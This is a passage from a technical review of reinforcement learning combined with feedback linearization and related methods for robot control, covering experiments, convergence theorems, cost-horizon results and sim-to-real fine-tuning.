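In another test the motors could supply at most 45 newton-meters. The group added constraints to the learning problem, which improved the controller's performance under the limit.

The learned controller failed on a gait far from the ones used in training, even though the linearizing controller it approximates would work for any gait.

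The method also needs the original controller to carry the robot through much of a step. A real walking robot must get through the start of a step to reach the end, so if it falls at once, the data contain little about the rest. The double pendulum did not have this restriction because its rollouts could start anywhere and lasted a quarter of a second, too short for the bad nominal controller to spoil them.

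### A less successful attempt with a car

Three other Berkeley researchers, Estrada, Li and Cai, had more trouble when they tried to steer a simulated car along a planned path in *Feedback Linearization of Car Dynamics for Racing via Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Westenbroek and Prabhu advised them. The nominal model had the wrong distance between the car's center of mass and its rear axle. The researchers trained the correction with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses past data and rewards randomness in the controller's choices.

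Without learning, the average return was −1,400, on a scale where zero means perfect tracking. The best run reached −350, but the car still made wrong turns and missed the endpoint. Most of the other runs settled between −700 and −900 within about ten epochs, and some broke down numerically. The researchers concluded that the result depended on the random seed. They had planned to test the controller in a more realistic racing simulator and trained a second network to convert accelerations into gas and brake commands, but they never ran it with the controller.

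The scoring may have caused part of the trouble. Estrada and colleagues scored the distance from the planned state at every step, so an early mistake worsens the score for many later steps, even if the later inputs are correct. The algorithm then has to determine which input caused the error. The loss in the ICRA paper instead compares each input with its immediate effect.

The determinant of the nominal controller's decoupling matrix equals the car's speed, so the controller is undefined at a standstill and requires very fast steering at low speeds. The printed drift term is also wrong. A turning car's sideways acceleration grows with the square of its speed, but the printed term grows with the speed and doesn't have the units of an acceleration. If the code used that formula, the learner had to correct a much worse model than one with only the wrong axle distance.

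### Tests from 2026

*Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (da Silva Lima and Bessa, 2026) combined feedback linearization with REINFORCE to control the pitch of a simulated two-rotor device. With the paper's parameters, the nominal controller produces 61 percent of the requested acceleration and leaves 23 percent of gravity's pull uncancelled, a smaller error than in the Berkeley pendulum test. Over 100 simulations from random starting states, the learned controller tracked a sinusoid more accurately than the nominal one while using similar motor voltages. It also kept its error low in 100 more simulations with an added oscillating disturbance.

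The researchers learned a single additive correction instead of separate terms for β and α. The effect of an error in the input gain depends on the commanded acceleration, which the network does not receive. The network must infer it from the pitch, the desired path, and their speeds, which ties the correction more closely to the kind of path used in training.

Plain REINFORCE was unstable, and at the lowest learning rate it had not converged after 15,000 episodes. A version that used a second network to predict the expected return, and judged each action against that prediction, became stable after about 2,500 episodes. Each episode lasted up to 60 seconds, so this took as much as 42 hours of motion for one joint, compared with 104 minutes for Baxter's seven joints.

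Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji (2026), in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control*, studied a simulated rehabilitation robot that moves a leg with three cables. They started with computed torque control, the usual name for feedback linearization on robot arms, and added a learned torque with a fixed limit at each joint. They trained this addition with DDPG, which stores and reuses past trials. In a run where the model parameters were 10 percent off for part of the time and random torques were applied later, the learned torque reduced the root-mean-square (RMS) tracking error from 22.1 to 12.8 millimeters.

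They also compared the learned correction with a disturbance observer, a conventional device that estimates the unexplained torque and cancels it. On a path resembling a walking motion, the error while the random torques acted was 19.8 millimeters with computed torque alone, 6.7 with the observer and 5.7 with the learned correction. The observer came close even though its correction limits were only a fifth as large. Over the whole run, its error was much larger, at 20.5 millimeters compared with 7.2 for the learned correction.

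In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran a related hardware test with a different nominal controller. They added a learned correction to a combination of predictive control, which plans inputs over a short horizon, and a disturbance observer. They trained the correction in a simulator adjusted to match their six-joint arm, then used the controller on the arm without retraining, whereas the Baxter training took place on the arm itself. Over ten trials per path, the average error fell by 27.8 percent on a circle and 16.7 percent on a figure-eight.

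The 2026 tests come with more numbers and more reported failures than the 2020 papers, so their gains are easier to judge. But both 2026 tests of linearizing controllers took place in simulation, with smaller model errors than the Berkeley group had used, so neither is stronger evidence than the Baxter experiment that the method works on a real machine.

### Signs that training has failed

The reward can rise during training even when the learned correction is useless. In *A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control* (2026), a learned correction for a cable-driven arm cut the position error by 32 percent compared with its random starting point. But after 50 million steps the mean error was still 162 millimeters, while the base controller alone had a median error of 3.7 millimeters on reachable targets. A learned correction should therefore be compared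 with the base controller on the same task.

The car experiments showed that one good run is weak evidence. Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji trained five new controllers from different seeds and tested each after 60 and 80 episodes. All five passed the test at 60 episodes. By 80, one controller's error had risen from 19.4 to 25.4 millimeters, and its correction was at or near a limit 99.8 percent of the time. A correction stuck at its limit no longer responds to the state, and more training can cause this in a controller that used to work.

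Tracking error can fall even as the machine violates its limits more often. On a circular path, the learned correction reduced the leg robot's RMS error by 45 percent, but readings outside the joint limits rose from 44 to 101. Adding a penalty to the score does not reliably fix this. When the researchers penalized torques that the cables could not supply, the robot almost stopped requesting them, but tracking error rose by two thirds and the robot violated its joint limits at 160 of 1,001 time steps, up from none.

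Motors that respond late or reach their limits can change which controller has the smaller error. With cable forces capped at 70 newtons, the error was 13.4 millimeters with the learned correction and 20.6 millimeters with computed torque alone. Adding a 30-millisecond lag in the forces raised these errors to 30.5 and 25.5 millimeters, respectively. Engineers who train in simulation should therefore include realistic lag and force limits before trusting the comparison.

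Rapid oscillation is a warning sign on real hardware. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller trained on an inaccurate linear model failed to balance a pendulum on a cart in three of five runs. In the other two, the cart and pendulum oscillated rapidly without settling.

Average results should be reported with the number of runs they exclude. When Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji varied masses, inertias and lengths in 18 tests, both controllers finished in only eight, so the average improvement covers fewer than half of the tests. Kallinikidis and colleagues report the number of diverging runs alongside the median errors, and include a controller built from the true coordinates as a reference.

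If a safety filter can override the learned torque, the engineer should also record how often it does. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes earlier work that added a learned correction to computed torque control and used such a filter. On arms with many joints, the filter was active up to about 70 percent of the time, so good tracking there is weak evidence that the learned correction worked.

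## Learning during operation and choosing outputs that can be stabilized

In the Berkeley tests described so far, the engineer trained the controller before using it. In the 2020 follow-up on adaptive control, Westenbroek, Tomlin and colleagues let the controller keep learning while it tracks a desired path, updating its parameters after every time step. They prove how close to zero the tracking and parameter errors eventually get.

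### An ideal update and a noisy approximation

The follow-up keeps two assumptions of Theorem 1, that the controller is linear in its parameters and that some setting of them reproduces the correct controller. Let φ now be the difference between the current parameters and that setting. Let e collect the tracking errors and their derivatives below the γ-th. With perfect cancellation, the tracking law gives ė = Ce, where the feedback gains determine the stable matrix C. With imperfect parameters it gives

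ė = Ce + BWφ.

Wφ is the amount by which y^(γ) differs from v, and B adds this difference to the highest derivative in e. W consists of the basis functions multiplied by the plant's decoupling matrix. For the pendulum with the learned correction a sin θ + bv, W is the row (sin θ, v), and φ is (a − 7.5, b − 0.875).

The ideal update moves the parameters down the slope of the squared miss ½‖Wφ‖²:

φ̇ = −WᵀWφ.

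For the pendulum, this update changes a at a rate of −sin θ times the miss, and b at a rate of −v times the miss. In general, the engineer can't run it because W contains the unknown decoupling matrix.

A policy gradient approximates it. At each time step the controller computes its input, adds Gaussian noise w with variance σ², and holds the result for Δt. From the errors before and after, it computes

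R = ½‖(e_{k+1} − e_k)/Δt − Ce_k‖²,

which is roughly the squared miss. It then takes a REINFORCE step, changing the parameters by −ΔtRGᵀw/σ², where G is the derivative of the controller's output with respect to the parameters. Averaged over the noise, the step follows the ideal update, with an error of order Δt(1 + σ + σ²). Its random scatter is of order 1/σ. The method needs no separate rollouts or restarts.

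### How close the errors get to zero

The proof treats the real process as the ideal one with disturbances. Let X combine the tracking error e and the parameter error φ. If the data vary enough, X shrinks in the ideal process at least as fast as M exp(−ζt), where ζ is the decay rate and M allows for temporary growth. Sampling and noise disturb X in every interval of length Δt, but the effect of each disturbance decays at the same rate, so only about the last 1/(ζΔt) disturbances matter. Each disturbance has a systematic part of order Δt², and these parts add up to order Δt/ζ. Each also has a random part of order Δt/σ. The random parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number and is of order √(Δt/(ζσ²)).

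The theorem makes this precise. For some constants C₁ and C₂, the average of X after k steps satisfies

‖E[X_k]‖ ≤ M exp(−ζkΔt)‖X₀‖ + MC₁Δt(1 + σ + σ²)/ζ,

and with probability at least 1 − λ,

‖X_k − E[X_k]‖ ≤ C₂M√(Δt ln(2/λ)/(ζσ²)).

The first term of the average vanishes with time, but the second, a bias, remains.

With Δt = 0.05, σ² = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the bias term is 0.071 and the deviation term is 1.36, leaving out the constants and ζ. Quartering Δt to 0.0125 quarters the bias term and halves the deviation term to 0.68. Quartering σ² to 0.025 instead doubles the deviation term to 2.72 and lowers the bias term by only 16 percent. The deviation bound keeps shrinking as σ² grows, but the theorem applies only to noise below a fixed level. Larger noise also disturbs the plant more, by an amount of order Δtσ in each interval.

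Shortening Δt amplifies measurement errors, which the theorem leaves out because it assumes exact measurements. Computing R for a joint usually requires differentiating the measured angle twice, so an error of 0.001 radians in one reading becomes an error of 0.4 in acceleration at Δt = 0.05 and 6.4 at Δt = 0.0125.

The probability also applies to one moment at a time. For the bound to hold at all 72,000 steps of an hour's operation with 95 percent probability, λ must be divided by 72,000, which roughly doubles the bound.

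### What the theorem assumes

Persistence of excitation is the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice. It requires the integral of WᵀW over every time window of some fixed length to stay above a positive multiple of the identity, so the data must keep determining every parameter for as long as the machine runs. A pendulum holding still at the horizontal violates this condition because sin θ = 1 and v = 0, so the controller can correct a but learns nothing about b.

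Weak excitation also loosens the bounds. If the pendulum covers the whole circle and v varies between −1 and 1, the averaged ideal update has a decay rate of about 1/3 per second. If the pendulum stays within 0.1 radians of hanging straight down, the rate drops to about 1/300. With the other constants unchanged, the bias bound grows a hundredfold and the deviation bound tenfold. The engineer cannot check the excitation condition beforehand, since W depends on where the learning controller drives the plant.

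The theorem assumes that the states and parameters remain bounded, which a stability proof normally has to establish. It therefore doesn't cover a learner that makes the plant's states grow without bound. The minimum-phase assumption is meant to keep the hidden coordinates η bounded, but X doesn't include them. They are bounded because the theorem assumes that the states are.

The noise is also assumed to be bounded, but the controller draws it from a Gaussian distribution, so it will eventually exceed any bound. Cutting the noise off at five standard deviations would fix this while affecting fewer than one draw in a million and barely changing the average update.

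Finally, the desired path must have continuous derivatives up to the γ-th, which excludes the square waves from the Baxter test.

Westenbroek and colleagues tried the scheme on a simulated double pendulum whose model had 1.3 times the true masses and lengths. Overestimating these values can do as much harm as underestimating them. On the single pendulum, the same error would give θ̈ = 2.2v + 6.9 sin θ. With their feedback, which places the eigenvalues at −1.5, an arm commanded to hang still would drift and settle about 78 degrees from the bottom.

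The learned part had 250 radial basis functions, with Δt = 0.05 and σ² = 0.1. Each joint followed a sum of sinusoids whose frequencies were not whole multiples of each other, so the motion would cover the whole operating region. The tracking error fell steadily and the system remained stable.

The simulation is better evidence for the method than for the theorem. Radial basis functions can only approximate the correct controller, and the group subtracted a baseline computed from past scores to reduce noise in the updates, which the theorem doesn't cover. The group didn't calculate the bounds' constants for this plant, so the bounds can't be compared with the observed error.

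Even when all the assumptions hold, the bounds allow large early errors and do not guarantee that the machine stays within chosen limits while it learns, so the scheme does not meet Tomlin's standard for safe learning.

### Why some outputs need longer planning

If one output gives a system unstable zero dynamics, an engineer may be able to choose another. Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues, including Tomlin, studied how this choice affects the work needed to find a stabilizing controller in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022).

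The controllers in this work minimize the accumulated cost ‖y‖² + ε‖u‖², where the engineer chooses the outputs y and the weight ε on control effort. A receding-horizon controller plans the inputs that minimize this cost over the next T seconds, applies the beginning of the plan, and then plans again. The shortest T that stabilizes the plant is the measure of computational difficulty.

If the zero dynamics are exponentially stable, any horizon works once ε is small enough (Theorem 2). The controller then drives the outputs to zero quickly, and the hidden coordinates settle by themselves. This can require large inputs and cause chattering, but the engineer can trade a longer planning horizon for less control effort.

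If the hidden motion grows exponentially, lowering ε has the opposite effect. The paper's example is

ξ̇ = −2ξ + η + u, η̇ = −10ξ + η, y = ξ.

Without input, the plant is stable and its oscillations shrink as exp(−t/2). A controller that holds ξ at zero destabilizes it, because then η̇ = η and the hidden coordinate η doubles every 0.7 seconds. A controller that plans over a short horizon with a small penalty on effort will hold ξ at zero, because the objective doesn't penalize η directly and the growth of η leads to large penalties only beyond the horizon.

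With an infinite horizon and almost no penalty on control effort, the best controller instead keeps ξ near 0.2η, which turns η̇ = η into η̇ = −η but makes the output nonzero. Starting from η = 1, the accumulated squared output is at least 0.02, however small the penalty on effort.

Solving this example's planning problem with continuous replanning gives a required horizon of approximately ½ ln(0.04/ε) for small ε, which is 3.0 seconds at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 seconds at ε = 10⁻⁶. According to the paper's general lemma, a small enough ε makes every horizon up to a chosen limit fail. This is slightly too strong, because at ε = 10⁻⁴ and a horizon of half a millisecond, the planned inputs are so weak that this plant still settles on its own.

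For some plants, no choice of ε makes a short horizon work. Theorem 3 covers plants whose hidden motion grows exponentially and whose state, without control, moves away from the target in every direction. A small ε makes the controller neglect the hidden motion, and a large ε makes it too weak to stabilize the plant.

The theorems also allow the outputs, but not their derivatives or the inputs, to appear in the equations for the hidden coordinates. A controller that drives an output to zero very quickly creates large temporary speeds, and without this restriction those speeds can destabilize the hidden coordinates even when the zero dynamics are stable.

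### A flexible arm outside the theorem

The group suspected that reinforcement learning would have the same difficulty. They tested this by using soft actor-critic to balance a simulated arm upright, with a spring connecting the arm to its motor. The cost penalizes an output, which can be either the arm's angle or the motor's angle. If the output is the arm's angle, the relative degree is four and there are no zero dynamics. Choosing the motor's angle lowers the relative degree to two and leaves the arm's motion hidden from the output.

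When the cost penalized the arm's angle, the algorithm quickly learned to stabilize the arm for small ε but struggled for large ε. When it penalized the motor's angle, the algorithm struggled at every ε tested. The comparison used the best controllers found within 300,000 samples.

The simulated arm had no friction, and this puts it outside the instability theorem. If the motor's angle is held at zero, the angle x₁ of the arm obeys

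ẍ₁ = sin x₁ − Kx₁,

where the spring constant K is greater than 1. The quantity ½ẋ₁² + ½Kx₁² + cos x₁ then never changes, so the arm swings back and forth forever with the same amplitude. The zero dynamics are not asymptotically stable, which is enough for the paper's definition of non-minimum-phase. But the motion doesn't grow exponentially, as the theorem requires. The theorem's other condition fails too, because the uncontrolled arm has one direction in which its state approaches the upright position.

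The cost function may explain the poor result. Holding the motor still while the arm swings adds only εK²x₁² to the cost, for the effort of resisting the spring. If ε is small, stopping the swinging lowers the cost very little. With the arm's angle as output, the swinging adds x₁² directly. The test is good evidence that the choice of output matters to a learning algorithm, but not that exponentially growing hidden motion caused the poor result.

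### Judging actions by their immediate effect

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the planning horizon. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost k steps ahead by d^k, so the learner looks roughly 1/(1 − d) steps into the future. Learning with a large d usually takes more data. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, a paper without Tomlin, reduced the d that stabilization requires by adding a control Lyapunov function V to the cost:

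ℓ(x_k, u_k) + V(x_{k+1}) − V(x_k),

where ℓ is the usual cost of errors and effort. An action that lowers V now earns credit now. The min-norm paper also used such a function, but it required a valid one for the real plant, whereas here V can be an approximation.

The plant x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, with ℓ = x² + u², doubles its state at every step when the input is zero. Without an added term, the optimal controller stabilizes this plant only if the discount factor d exceeds 1/3. At d = 0, the optimal input is zero and the state grows without limit. Adding V = 5x² changes the optimal input at d = 0 to −(5/3)x, which cuts the state to a third at every step.

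In general, if some input always lowers V by at least ℓ, the optimal controller stabilizes the plant for every d. Somewhat suboptimal controllers also stabilize it, and they can be further from optimal under the new cost than under the old one. If V is only roughly right, a larger d lets the learner accept a temporary rise in V for a later gain. At d = 1, including V doesn't change which controllers are optimal. The proofs only cover bringing a noise-free system to rest at a single point, so they don't apply to a walking robot.

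The hardware tests used d = 0. On an A1, a four-legged robot, the group designed V from a simplified linear model and learned corrections to the accelerations requested by an existing controller. Five minutes of data from 30 episodes greatly improved the robot's speed tracking. With an unmodeled load of a third of the robot's mass, one minute of data cut the tracking error to about a third. In a simulated comparison of speed tracking, the method took about 2,000 steps to reach an accuracy that the standard cost first reached after about 24,000.

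Designing V by hand was harder for a cart that must swing a pendulum upright. The group trained a controller in simulation, but it failed on the real cart despite working in simulation. They kept this controller and trained a small addition to it, using the controller's learned estimate of future cost as V. After one 10-second run on the hardware, the pendulum swung up and stayed up, though its motion near the top was rough and the controller failed from some starting positions. After a second run, the controller was reliable and recovered from several pushes. These 20 seconds were in addition to more than five hours of simulated experience.

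### Using a simulator to judge progress

The cart experiment led to simulation-guided fine-tuning (SGFT). In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025), Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues apply it to robot arms that handle objects. They first train a controller in simulation, together with a value function that estimates the future reward from each state. On the real robot, they add the change in this value to the reward and optimize only over the next one to four steps, so the robot learns from real data how to reach the states that had high value in simulation.

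For this to work, the simulator's value function has to be "improvable" on the real robot, which means that at every state, some action must make the reward plus the discounted value of the next state at least as large as the current value. The paper's example is a pendulum with an unmodeled force. If the motor can cancel the force, the pendulum can make exactly the same motions as in simulation. This argument would fail if the force exceeded the motor's torque limit.

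They prove that short horizons can give nearly optimal controllers when the condition holds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step horizon and no error in the learned model, an earlier bound multiplied the value function's error by 99, whereas theirs multiplies it by 0.99, apart from constants.

The experiments covered five tasks on a Franka arm: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Controllers transferred directly from simulation did poorly. SGFT reached 100 percent success on hammering and pushing within an hour of fine-tuning, and 70 percent on insertion within two hours. SGFT also did better than a version with the value-based reward but no shortened horizon, which suggests that the reward alone does not explain the gain. The robot relied on markers and color detection to locate objects, and tuning the methods for the real robot took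 a lot of time.

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) go further in separating the goal from the motion. In simulation, they learn a model of the robot's dynamics, a reward model and a value function from camera images or other sensor data. On the real robot, they update only the dynamics model and use it to plan. The 2020 papers, by contrast, avoided learning a model of the plant.

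With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method improved on two assembly tasks and on walking over foam and a slippery slope, typically scoring about twice as high as any competing method. SGFT avoided the collapse of other fine-tuning methods but needed much more data. When the researchers also let the value function change on the real robot, the controller lost what it had learned in simulation. But if the value function stays fixed, the robot stops improving once that function can no longer distinguish good attempts from better ones.
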